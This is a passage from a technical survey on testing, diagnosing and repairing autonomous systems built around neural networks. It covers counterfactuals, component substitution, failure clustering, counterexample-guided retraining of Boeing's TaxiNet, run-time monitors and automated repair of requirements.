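| Random changes, with an M5 model tree | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

"Changes needed" is the share of fixes that stopped working when the researchers undid the changes to an input. For "changes enough", they kept the changed values, randomised the rest and counted how many tests still passed. The last column is the share of new tests that passed when they varied the changed values within the limits of the assertion.

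The version that fixed the most failures was also the least precise. It searches its collection for the most similar passing tests, which may differ from the failing test in many irrelevant ways. For two of the three systems, the researchers could not calculate the "changes enough" measure because this version's fixes had changed every input value. About 29% of the new tests that followed its assertions still failed.

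A counterfactual also explains a failure in terms of the test's inputs, so it may not identify the faulty component. For example, starting further from an obstacle would prevent many crashes, whether the fault was in the network, the controller or the brakes.

### Component substitution

An engineer can check whether the network caused the failure by repeating the run with the controller receiving true values from the simulator instead of the network's output. Dreossi and colleagues used their perfect network to make the same comparison across a range of speeds and distances.

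In the invented trace, a true label from the start would make the car brake at 44 metres and stop 26 metres from the obstacle. The robustness value would rise from −3 to 2, and the speed limit would now determine it. The engineer can also correct the label for only part of the run. With a true label from 1 second onwards, the car would stop 14 metres away and still pass, so the error in the first second would not have caused the failure on its own.

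Engineers can substitute other parts too. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) tests Openpilot, a driver-assistance system, with a tool called FusED. The tool looks for faults in sensor fusion, the step that combines readings from several sensors. A fusion fault occurs when the combined value is less accurate than at least one sensor's reading by more than a set tolerance. Many such faults could be harmless, so FusED first searches for crashes, then replaces the fusion method and checks whether each crash still happens.

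Substitution can be misleading if the replacement differs from the original in more than accuracy. A real network takes time to process an image, while the simulator can supply the true value immediately. If the crash disappears, the cause may have been the delay rather than the label. Giving the true values the same delay would separate these two causes. A controller may also have been tuned to a network that always underestimates distances. True distances could then make the car brake too late, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the network was not at fault.

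A test can also pass by chance. If it fails in only 60% of runs, the next run has a 40% chance of passing whatever the engineer replaces. The probability of five passes in a row by chance is about 1%.

### What each method requires

| Method | Access needed | Must runs be repeatable? | Extra simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace diagnosis | Signals named in the requirement | No | None |
| CPSDebug | Internal signals | No, if the failing run recorded them | Enough passing runs to infer properties |
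| Delta debugging | Test inputs and results | Yes, or repeated runs for each shortened test | One or more for each shortened test |
| Counterfactual explanation | Test inputs and results | Yes, or repeated runs for each change | Many to train a model such as DeCaF's, then at least one for each change |
| Component substitution | The connection between components, and true values | Yes, or repeated runs for each replacement | At least one for each replacement |

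The training tests can take a long time to run. For each requirement on two of its systems, DeCaF ran 50 searches of up to 300 steps, or as many as 15,000 simulations. At a minute each, 15,000 simulations would take more than ten days, though engineers could reuse the trained model for every failure of that requirement.

### When two components are at fault

The aircraft failed only after two sensors had broken. A failure can similarly require faults in both a learned component and an ordinary one. Suppose the car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 12 metres per second and must stop more than 5 metres away from it. The network recognises the obstacle two seconds late, and worn brakes decelerate the car at 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

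| Network | Brakes | Distance at which the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good | 32 m |
| Late | Good | 8 m |
| Correct | Worn | 26 m |
| Late | Worn | 2 m |

Only the last combination fails. The failure disappears when an engineer replaces the network's output with true values, and also when an engineer replaces the brakes. Both parts contributed, but an engineer who tries only one replacement might blame and repair only that part.

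If each fault is serious enough to cause a failure alone, an engineer who substitutes one part at a time could wrongly clear both. Suppose the car starts 44 metres away and its brakes slow it by only 1.8 metres per second every second. It stops 4 metres away with these brakes and a correct network, and 2 metres away with good brakes and a late network. Both distances are too close, so replacing either part alone does not prevent the failure.

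The other methods can also miss one of the faults. A counterfactual that makes the smallest change may correct only one of two contributing conditions. Delta debugging keeps both conditions if the failure needs both, but discards one if either is enough. CPSDebug can list both faults, as it did for the aircraft, provided both produce unusual signals. Testing every combination of original and replaced parts is thorough, but takes 2^n simulations for n parts. For perception, prediction and planning, that is 8 simulations, or 240 if each combination needs 30 runs.

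## Grouping failures into distinct kinds

A long search can produce hundreds of failing runs, too many to diagnose one by one. Many of them usually fail for the same reason, so engineers sort the runs into failure modes, which are groups of counterexamples that share a cause, and study a few from each group.

### The error table

Grouping failures often starts from an error table, which lists the semantic features of each counterexample. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues introduced the table in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). They distinguish ordered features, such as brightness, from unordered ones, such as car model. The table can also include descriptions that the sampler did not select directly. For example, if the sampler selected background 27, another column can record that this background shows a forest.

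The following table is an invented example. In 10 of 30 randomly chosen tests, an automatic brake failed to stop for a parked car. Brightness runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (glaring), and the parked car's position from 0 (left edge of the road) to 1 (right edge).

| Test | Car colour | Road | Brightness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Forest | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | White | Forest | 0.2 | 0.4 |
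| 3 | Red | City | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 | White | Forest | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 5 | Silver | Forest | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | White | Motorway | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 7 | White | Forest | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | White | City | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 9 | Blue | Motorway | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | White | Forest | 1.0 | 0.6 |

### Recurring values and the need for passing runs

For unordered features, the simplest analysis finds the most common values and combinations of values. Seven of the ten failures involve a white car, six a forest road and five both. The number of possible feature combinations grows quickly, with ten features giving 1,013 combinations of two or more, so Dreossi and colleagues suggest limiting how many features the analysis combines.

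They tried this on 500 pictures that a car-detecting network got wrong. Thirteen of them showed a forest road with one white car seen from behind and the other cars facing the camera. They concluded that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But 13 pictures are only 2.6% of the failures, and this combination may have been just as common among the pictures the network got right, which the error table does not include.

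In the invented example, the 20 passing runs change the picture considerably.

| Feature | Failing runs | Passing runs | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tests | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| White car | 7 | 14 | 33% |
| Forest road | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Brightness 0.3 or less | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| Brightness between 0.3 and 0.8 | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Brightness 0.8 or more | 4 | 4 | 50% |

White is the most common colour among the failures only because most of the parked cars were white. The brake failed for a third of the cars, whether they were white or not. But the failure rate on forest roads was twice the overall rate.

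### Principal component analysis

Counting works poorly for ordered features such as brightness, because two tests rarely have exactly the same value. Dreossi and colleagues use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the failures are most spread out. This direction is a list of weights, one for each feature, whose squares add up to 1. For the invented table, the weights are 0.96 for brightness and 0.28 for position, and this direction accounts for 93% of the total variation.

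Their paper interprets such weights in two opposite ways. Its explanation of the method says that a small weight means the network is sensitive to the feature, while a large weight means the feature hardly matters. But in the experiment with 500 pictures, the paper concludes that the network is sensitive to the three features with the largest weights: the first car's sideways position (0.74), brightness (0.45) and contrast (0.44).

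The first interpretation fits the method better. If failures occur at every brightness, brightness probably has little to do with them. However, this interpretation assumes that the failures form a single group. In the invented table, the large weight for brightness would suggest that brightness doesn't matter, although the brake never failed in medium light. The failures are spread out because they lie at both ends of the range, and principal component analysis does not show that the middle is empty. Engineers should at least plot the failures before interpreting the weights.

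### k-means clustering

k-means clustering divides the rows into k groups. It starts with k points as provisional centres, assigns each row to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its rows, and repeats the last two steps until no row changes group.

Suppose k is 2 and the starting centres are tests 1 and 2, a poor choice because both are dim. In the first round, tests 1 and 5 go to the first centre and the other eight to the second. The first centre then moves to (0.1, 0.5) and the second to (0.575, 0.6), where each pair gives brightness and then position. In the second round, all six dim tests are closer to the first centre and all four bright ones to the second. The centres settle at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.7). An engineer might suspect from this that the network misses cars both in poor light and in glare.

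The user has to choose k. One guide is the sum of squared distances between the rows and their centres. For the invented table, this sum is 1.45 with one group, 0.18 with two and 0.12 with three. Adding the second group gives most of the decrease, and the third only splits the dim tests into those with positions of 0.4 and 0.6. The sum always reaches zero when every failure has its own group, so a low value alone does not justify more groups.

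Distances also depend on units, so if the position were in centimetres, it would dominate the result. Colours and road types have no natural average, so k-means cannot use them without a numerical encoding.

### Decision rules and spurious failures

A rule is often more useful than a cluster because engineers can read it and check it against what they know. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (Jodat, Chandar and colleagues, 2023) learns such rules from both passing and failing tests. A set of rules that predicts which tests will fail is called a failure model.

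The main aim was to find spurious failures, which are due to invalid or unrealistic test conditions. In one example, an autopilot had to bring an aircraft to a given altitude within 500 seconds. Under one rule in the failure model, the test fails if the pitch control is at −28 or below and the throttle is at 0.1 or below for the first 300 seconds. According to the aircraft's handbook, climbing requires raising the nose and using enough throttle, so the autopilot was not at fault, and further tests of this kind would waste simulation time.

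Learning reliable rules takes many tests, but each run took about half a minute for an autopilot and about four and a half minutes for a network traffic management system. Jodat and colleagues therefore trained a fast model to predict each test's score, where a negative score means failure. If the model predicts 8 and its average error is 2, the true score probably lies between 6 and 10, so the program records a pass without running the simulation. If the model predicts −1, the range from −3 to 1 includes both passing and failing scores, so the program runs the simulation. The program trains seven types of model and always uses the one with the smallest error.

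The researchers evaluated the method on 16 requirements. On average, the failure models classified 83% of new random tests correctly. They caught 88% of the failures, and 72% of the tests they predicted to fail did fail. With purely random test generation, they caught 83% of the failures, and 57% of the predicted failures were correct. Even the 72% figure was too low for discarding tests automatically, so the researchers kept only rules with no exceptions in the data and checked them by hand.

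For the network system, an expert confirmed that all seven rules describe overload that no design could handle. One rule limited the combined traffic in three high-priority classes, and the expert said he could not have worked it out from his own knowledge and existing tests. For the autopilot, 47 of the 56 rules could be confirmed from the handbook. The other nine may describe real faults, so they are the ones to investigate first.

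Failures labeled "spurious" can still occur in practice, because a tired pilot or a broken sensor can produce an input that the designers considered invalid. Jodat and colleagues suggest using the rules to build safeguards against such inputs. Their study did not cover deep-learning models.

### Rules for an object detector

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues applied a similar idea to a network that finds cars in pictures (*A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*, 2019). They wrote four Scenic programs and rendered the resulting scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. For each program, they generated 950 pictures for learning rules and another 950 for testing the rules. A picture counted as a failure if the network missed too many cars or reported too many that were not there.

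Two methods extracted the rules. A decision tree splits all the pictures by yes-or-no questions about their features until most pictures in each group have the same result. The anchor method starts from one picture and looks for a few conditions that are enough to produce the same result in similar pictures. It queries a model trained to imitate the network's successes and failures, which saves the time needed to generate new pictures.

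To test a rule, the researchers added it to the Scenic program as a constraint and generated 500 new pictures. The table shows the best failure rule for each program.

| Scene | Failure rule | Failures before | Failures with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car intruding over a traffic island | One particular model, at most 8.84 metres away, in one part of the map | 34.7% | 87.2% |
| One car partly hiding another at a junction | After 7:30, any weather except "neutral", first car less than 11.3 metres away | 27.7% | 44.9% |
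| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | Neutral weather, before 8:00, limits on one car's heading and another's colour | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, oncoming car over the line | Three particular models, two of them in particular colours | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The first rule is surprising, because one would expect a nearby car to be easier to detect. The third rule fits the low morning sun that the researchers deliberately placed in front of the camera.

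Kim and colleagues report very low recall for these rules, in some cases zero, so the rules missed nearly all the failures among the test pictures. The rule for the last scene is so narrow that, if the program picks each car's model at random from the 14 available, only one scene in 2,744 has the right three models, even before the colour conditions. Kim and colleagues also state that their best failure rules cover between 69% and 96% of the original feature space, which is hard to reconcile with a first rule that requires one model out of 14.

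Rules for successful detection were broader. In the first scene, the network was correct in 65.3% of pictures overall and in 89.4% of those where the car was more than about 11 metres away.

### Grouping runs by what happened over time

An error table describes the conditions of a test but not how the run unfolded. Two cars might start a lane change under nearly the same conditions, and one might swing too far while the other never reaches the new lane. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, group runs by their behaviour. The user supplies a temporal-logic formula with some numbers left open:

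F(lane change and F(0,τ](x − x_ref > a))

Here x is the car's position and x_ref is the planned position. The formula means that at some point the car changes lane and, within τ seconds, strays more than a metres beyond the planned path. For each run, a program finds the largest a for which the formula is true, then the smallest τ for which it is true with that a. It can do this quickly by repeatedly halving the search range, because a car that strays by more than 0.8 metres has also strayed by more than 0.5. Each run becomes a point with coordinates a and τ, and an ordinary clustering method can group the points.

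With seven example runs, this gave three groups: cars that followed the path closely, cars that did not follow it at all, and cars that followed it but swung too far. The researchers link these to a good controller, an incorrect one, and one that needs tuning. A common alternative, dynamic time warping, compares the shapes of the curves after stretching them in time. It grouped a run with a small swing and a run with a much larger one because they looked alike before the lane change.

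The program then draws a box around each group and translates the box into a formula, which it can use to sort new runs. In a test of a diesel engine's controller, the method found two separate groups of overshoots, one soon after a change in the target value and one later. The two groups could have different causes, but a pass-or-fail verdict would not have distinguished them.

The grouping depends on the formula and the number of groups, both of which the user chooses. In a study of motorway traffic, one group of 115 trajectories contained very different behaviours. One car moved over a lane, stayed there for about a minute and moved over again, while another used the outer lane to overtake and then crossed two lanes in quick succession. The researchers had to split the group again. In *Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (2019), Mohammadinejad,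 Deshmukh and colleagues propose learning the formulas automatically. *Time Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (2018) uses formulas of this kind to measure how similar two runs are.

### Grouping images by what happens inside the network

All these methods need recorded features or signals, but a photograph taken on a real road has no label for glare unless someone adds one. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool that groups misclassified images by how the network processed them. It is based on the idea that errors with the same cause should involve the same parts of the network.

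For each misclassified image, HUDD works backwards from the network's output, giving every neuron a relevance score. HUDD divides each neuron's score among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with a score of 0.9 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two others, those two get 0.6 and 0.3 from it. The scores for one layer form a heatmap.

A heatmap can help explain a single error, but *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) points out that engineers cannot realistically inspect every image that caused one. HUDD groups these images by hierarchical clustering, based on the distance between each pair of heatmaps. Each image starts as its own cluster, and HUDD repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the variation within clusters. It uses the number of clusters beyond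 which adding more makes them only slightly more compact. It repeats this for every layer of the DNN and keeps the clusters from the layer where they are most compact.

In the experiments, HUDD grouped between 506 and 5,371 misclassified images into between 11 and 20 clusters. A reviewer who looks at five images from each cluster therefore sees at most 100. The tool can also show a whole cluster as an animation, at about 100 images a minute.

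One of the networks used pictures of a driver's eye to decide which of eight directions the driver was looking in. Fahmy and colleagues describe five clusters with three kinds of remedy:

- In two clusters, the eye was looking close to the boundary between two directions. More training images of such cases could help.
- In two others, the eye was closed or looking straight ahead, and the network had no category for either. Retraining alone would not fix this, because someone first had to add the categories.
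- In the last, the simulator had produced unlikely face positions that left the pupil barely visible. The simulator needed correcting.

*Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (2022) likewise credits HUDD with identifying all three kinds of problem. Grouping images by the network's wrong answer would not be enough, because the same cause can produce different wrong answers. The network had no suitable category for eyes looking straight ahead, so it labelled some "top centre" and others "top left".

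HUDD needs access to the network's internals, and it leaves the engineer to name the cause. Some clusters contain varied images with no clear common cause. HUDD also groups the network's errors, which may be harmless, rather than failures of the whole system.

### What an engineer can do with each kind of group

| Kind of group | What it requires | What the engineer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
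| k-means cluster | Numerical features for each failure | See typical conditions and generate tests close to them |
| Decision rule | Features for passing and failing tests | Check the rule against known limits, then generate or exclude matching tests |
| Temporal-logic cluster | Recorded signals and usually a formula from the user | See how the runs went wrong and sort new runs automatically |
| Heatmap cluster | The network's internal values and the correct answers | Look for a shared cause in the images and find similar ones for retraining |

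### Testing a group with new runs

Groups of failures can reflect the sampler's search more than the system's behavior. Suppose an active sampler found test 10 in the invented table and added 40 near copies of it. The share of failures on forest roads would rise from 60% to 92%, even though the brake had not changed. To reduce this effect, engineers can use a passive sampler or reject new failures that are too similar to earlier ones. In their 2018 study, Dreossi and colleagues calculated the distance between two pictures by counting differences in background and car models and adding the distance between their numerical features. Two pictures of the same scene, with the car moved slightly, were 0.48 apart, and a picture with a different background and car was 2.0 from the first. Requiring a minimum distance of 0.5 raised the average time to find a failure from 30 to 55 seconds.

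A group is only a hypothesis until new tests with the same features also fail. For the dim group in the invented table, an engineer could generate 20 new tests with a brightness of 0.1 to 0.3 and a position of 0.4 to 0.6. If 14 of them fail, chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the overall failure rate of one in three, 14 or more of 20 tests would fail less than once in a thousand times.

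The new tests should also separate features that occurred together. Five of the six dim failures were on forest roads, so the cause could be the darkness or the trees. Testing dim city roads and well-lit forest roads would help identify which.

Dreossi and colleagues ran a test of this kind by limiting their sampler to the patterns in an error table. The limited sampler found 329 misclassified pictures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling and 287 for Halton sampling, which does not use an error table. The patterns had some predictive value, but the network still classified nearly 97% of the matching pictures correctly.

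Even a group that passes such a test may have the wrong explanation if the table lacks the relevant feature. The weakest of the four failure rules from Kim and colleagues was for the junction scene. They suspect this was because the game added pedestrians near the camera without the Scenic program requesting them, and the network often mistook them for cars. The game provided no data about these pedestrians, so no rule could mention them.

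## Repairing the system with counterexamples

Once engineers know which conditions make a system fail, they can repair the network, the controller or the requirement, or stop using the system under those conditions. For a learned component, they usually try retraining first, with the failures added to the training data.

### Counterexample-guided data augmentation

Data augmentation means enlarging a training set with altered copies of the data already in it. For pictures, engineers usually crop, mirror or blur them. These copies cost almost nothing, but they take no account of what the network has already learned. In their 2018 study, Dreossi and colleagues instead added only new pictures that the network got wrong. The procedure has five steps:

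1. A sampler picks a value for each semantic feature, such as the background and the position of each car.
2. An image generator turns these values into a picture and supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label the picture by hand.
3. The network processes the picture.
4. If the network's answer is wrong, the program saves the picture for training and adds its features to the error table, which can guide the sampler later.
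5. When there are enough saved pictures, the engineers train the network on the old and new pictures together. They can then repeat the procedure with the retrained network.

The network in the study, squeezeDet, draws a box around each car it detects. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the car's true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars in the picture that it detects. A picture was a counterexample if either figure was below 0.75. Each picture contained one to three cars, so missing a single car put recall below that threshold.

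The generator had 14 features. It pasted cars from a library of 36 models onto 35 road backgrounds and varied the brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The researchers first trained the network on 1,500 random pictures, and it reached precision and recall of about 98% on 750 others. They then used four sampling methods to find 1,500 counterexamples each. They added half of each set to the training data and used the other half as a test set. A fifth test set mixed counterexamples from all four methods.

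For comparison, the researchers tried ordinary augmentation, in which they cropped, mirrored and blurred half of the original training pictures. The table shows averages over the five test sets, calculated from the published results for each set.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | Average time to find a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 0.60 | 0.72 | |
| Ordinary augmentation | 0.65 | 0.76 | |
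| Counterexamples, random sampling | 0.74 | 0.86 | 30 seconds |
| Counterexamples, random with a minimum distance | 0.75 | 0.86 | 55 seconds |
| Counterexamples, Halton | 0.76 | 0.85 | 92 seconds |
| Counterexamples, cross-entropy | 0.76 | 0.78 | Not reported |

Augmentation with counterexamples raised precision by 14 to 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for ordinary augmentation. Cross-entropy sampling raised recall by only 6 points, perhaps because its counterexamples resemble each other. Dreossi and colleagues consider Halton the best method overall and credit the variety of its images. They report that it raised recall by 14.57 points, but their own results average 13.3. At 13.3 points, Halton's gain in recall is about the same as that of random sampling, which found counterexamples three times as fast.

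The test sets also exaggerate the benefit of retraining because they consist of pictures that the original network got wrong. Almost any other network would do better on them, including one never trained on counterexamples. More seriously, the researchers did not try adding 750 new random pictures regardless of whether the network got them wrong, so it is unclear whether the counterexamples helped because they were failures or because they were new scenes.

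The error table reduced the number of pictures needed for retraining. The researchers retrained the network with 250 pictures that matched patterns in the table. On the mixed test set, its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.88, the same as with 750 counterexamples from random sampling.

### Repeating the procedure

Dreossi and colleagues also repeated the search and retraining several times, using random sampling. The first search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and they stopped a fourth after more than 50 hours. They treat the increasing search time as an informal sign that the network is becoming more trustworthy. Precision and recall on the original test set rose to 99.7%, so improving on the counterexamples had not made the network worse on ordinary pictures.

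The remaining failures became rarer but no less severe. The network's precision on newly found counterexamples was 0.70 in the first round, 0.59 in the second and 0.53 in the third. The network also lost some progress on older failures. Precision on the first round's counterexamples fell from 0.86 for the best second-round network to 0.84 for the best third-round network. Engineers therefore need to keep old counterexamples and test every new version on them.

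All these pictures came from one generator, and the researchers tested the network on its own, not in a vehicle.

### TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues tested, diagnosed and retrained a complete system, Boeing's taxiing system TaxiNet. A neural network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-written controller uses the two estimates to steer.

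Boeing gave the university researchers on the team a trained network without telling them which images it was trained on, so they could not search for failures where they knew the training data was sparse. After reaching their first conclusions, they learned how Boeing had trained the network. They then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, with similar results. The published figures come from this copy.

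The tests varied the six features of the Scenic program described earlier, which cover the aircraft's starting position and heading, the weather and the time of day. The researchers had also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

Boeing's requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many tests started up to 8 metres away, so the researchers used a weaker version for them:

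F[0,10] G(offset ≤ 1.5)

The aircraft has to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the simulation ends at 30 seconds.

"Eventually" allows the period in which the aircraft must stay close to start at any moment in the first ten seconds. A later start leaves fewer moments at which the aircraft could stray, so ten seconds is always the best choice. Under the rules for "always" and "eventually", the robustness value is therefore 1.5 minus the largest offset between 10 and 30 seconds. An aircraft whose largest offset in that period is 4 metres scores −2.5.

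The researchers ran more than 4,000 random tests. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of them, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway entirely.

### Diagnosing TaxiNet's failures

With only six features, Fremont and colleagues could look for patterns by plotting the robustness value against each one.

TaxiNet passed nearly every test in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attribute to dim light. At 8 am, it did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under a clear sky.

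Performance was similar along most of the runway, but aircraft that started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres typically veered off it. Their robustness values were around −30, meaning they ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. On the airport map, another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and the markings disappear there in the simulated pictures. Starting positions were spread evenly over 2,000 metres, so this stretch accounts for only about 7.5% of the tests. The crossing could explain many of the aircraft that left the runway, but not most of the 44.8% of tests that failed.

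The failures on clear afternoons were harder to explain. TaxiNet did very well at noon, when the light was strongest, so too much brightness could not be the cause. The researchers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera's view shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

To test whether the shadow was responsible, they wrote a scenario with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day varied. They ran it with shadows turned on in the flight simulator, then again with shadows turned off. Performance went up and down during the afternoon when shadows were on, but these swings disappeared when shadows were off. This is strong evidence that the shadow caused the swings, because nothing else differed between the two sets of runs.

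Finally, the researchers repeated the failed tests with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they concluded that the network's errors had caused all the failures.

### Retraining TaxiNet

For the first repair, the researchers trained a new network on new scenes drawn from the Scenic program they had used for testing, without using individual counterexamples. They took one picture from each scene and kept the number of pictures and the training settings the same as for the original network. They trained a second version on scenes chosen by Halton sampling.

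Neither version performed well at the intersection, so a third was trained on a different mix of runway positions. The share of training pictures from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres rose from 20% to 50%. The share from the first 400 metres, where the network also performed poorly, rose from 20% to 35%.

| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
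| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| More scenes from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from training on a wide range of conditions, before anyone had targeted a particular failure. The new training data also removed the effects of time of day and clouds, even though the researchers had added no extra pictures with shadows. They therefore did not need to diagnose the shadow problem to fix it, although the diagnosis gave them a specific failure to check for afterwards. The new networks also had an advantage in the tests because their training pictures came from the same scenario program as the test conditions.

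The difference between 82% and 83% could be due to chance, but the difference in how often the aircraft left the runway is too large for that. In 4,000 tests, it would leave about 156 times with one network and 24 with the other. Still, Fremont and colleagues report only one network of each kind, and training another of the same kind could give somewhat different results.

With the third version, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection, though it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. Over the rest of the runway, this version did worse than the other two retrained networks. The total number of pictures had not changed, so pictures of the stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres had fallen from 40% of the training data to 10%. Fremont and colleagues suggest that larger training sets might be necessary.

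They had adjusted these proportions by hand, but a search algorithm found nearly the same weak spots. They ran about 1,200 tests of the first retrained network with cross-entropy sampling, which shifts probability towards failures. The sampler ended up choosing starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 metres 79% of the time, between 1,200 and 1,400 metres 16%, and in the first 200 metres 5%.

### Why adding failures did not help

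It would be simpler to keep a trained network and train it further on its failures. The researchers tried this three times with the first retrained network, which had passed 82% of its tests. Each time, they enlarged its training data by 20% and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data, changing only the source of the extra pictures.

| Extra pictures | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
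| None (the network before further training) | 82% |
| Random scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from the failure distribution that cross-entropy sampling had learned | 82% |
| Scenes from the runway intersection | 73% |

Extra training on random scenes helped TaxiNet most. Training on pictures from the learned failure distribution gave no improvement, and training on pictures of the intersection made the network considerably worse. The 2018 study of the object detector did not include this comparison. TaxiNet benefited from more data, but concentrating that data on failures cancelled the benefit.

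The intersection's greater prominence in the data may have contributed to the drop to 73%, but it cannot explain it alone. The extra pictures came from a 200-metre stretch, a tenth of the runway, and raised that stretch's share of the data from 10% to 25%. The stretch had the same 25% share in the data for the network that passed 86% of its tests.

The two networks differed in other ways. The successful one was trained from scratch and on many more pictures of the start of the runway, while the other had already been trained when it was given a lopsided set of additional pictures. Fremont and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they report that none of these attempts did better than generating a larger training set and starting again.

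Another difficulty is that each training picture came from a newly sampled scene, so the data did not follow an aircraft through a failing run. In such a run, the network's error steers the aircraft off course, and the camera's later views depend on that error.

Even the best version of TaxiNet failed 14% of its tests. Fremont and colleagues call this clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system and point out that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment. They completed one round of testing and retraining and planned to try more rounds, more data and a more complex network.

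### Changing the controller

A controller that works with perfect information may work poorly with a network that makes mistakes. In the earlier invented example, a car approached an obstacle from 44 metres away at 12 metres per second. Its network took two seconds to recognise the obstacle, so the car stopped 2 metres from it instead of the required 5 or more.

Suppose the engineers lower the speed to 11 metres per second. The car now travels 22 metres before it starts to brake and another 15 while braking, so it stops about 7 metres away. It meets the requirement with the same slow network, but it also drives more slowly when the road is clear.

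A controller can also reject impossible estimates. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second cannot move 3 metres sideways in a tenth of a second, so if the network's estimate jumps that far, the controller could ignore it and use the previous one. This helps with isolated errors, but not when the network's estimates stay wrong, for example throughout a dim morning.

Any such change alters the closed loop, so the old test results may no longer apply. Engineers have to rerun the old counterexamples and search for new ones.

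### Restricting use with a run-time monitor

If engineers cannot remove a failure, they may be able to keep the system out of the conditions that cause it. A run-time monitor is a program that checks for those conditions while the system is operating and, when it detects one, hands control to a person or a simpler backup system. In the well-known Simplex architecture, the backup is a basic controller that engineers can verify, and it takes over before the main controller can bring the system into an unrecoverable state.

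A rule learned from counterexamples can serve as the monitor's condition if the vehicle can measure the features in the rule. This would be fairly easy for TaxiNet, because an aircraft can determine the time and its position on the runway without using the network. The monitor would also need to act early enough for a pilot to take over. If that takes ten seconds and the aircraft moves at 5 metres per second, the warning has to come at least 50 metres before the intersection.

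Such a rule can also disable a component when it works correctly. In the invented example of the automatic brake, the brake failed in 10 of 30 tests, always at a brightness of at most 0.3 or at least 0.8. A monitor that switched the brake off at those levels would prevent all ten failures, but it would also switch the brake off in 8 of the 20 tests that passed, leaving it available in only 12 of the 30.

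Those 12 tests produced no failures, but a system that fails one test in ten would still have a 28% chance of passing 12 in a row. The rule therefore needs new tests, especially near its limits. Switching off an emergency brake is safe only if a driver is paying attention, so the fallback needs testing as well.

A monitor should use a measurement, such as satellite positioning, that doesn't depend on the camera and network of the system it protects. Otherwise, an image that causes the network to make an error might also prevent the warning.

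A company can also impose a blanket restriction on use. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, restricted freeway driving in 2026 while it developed a fix for a software fault. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explained in a letter that the fault could allow a car to enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA's recall report (2026), Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and started to resume freeway service on 25 June. A blanket restriction requires no device to recognise the dangerous condition, but it also rules out many safe journeys.

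### Correcting the requirement

Sometimes the system behaves acceptably and the requirement is wrong. In VerifAI's driving tests, for example, a harmless pass in the next lane could break the five-metre distance rule. Retraining a network to avoid such passes would make no sense.

*Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct requirements automatically. A requirements table lists rules of the form "if this condition holds, that one must hold". The method takes a faulty rule and a set of recorded runs, and searches for a similar rule that all the runs satisfy.

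In one of their examples, the engine speed of a simulated car must stay at or below 4,650 revolutions per minute for any permitted throttle and brake setting. In the recorded run, it reaches about 4,765. There are two ways to repair the rule:

- Raise the limit to 4,800. The run then satisfies the rule by a margin of about 35.
- Keep the limit, but stop applying the rule once the throttle has been above 96.3% for 2.56 seconds. The engine can then exceed 4,650 without breaking the rule.

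The second repair works only because the rule no longer covers the period in which the violation occurred. To discourage such repairs, the method also takes into account how often the rule's condition applies, how much the rule has changed and whether it still makes sense. Every run would satisfy a limit of 46,500 revolutions per minute (rpm), but a limit that high would provide almost no information. Babikian and colleagues prefer a limit of 4,750 rpm, although their example engine would still exceed it by about 15 rpm.

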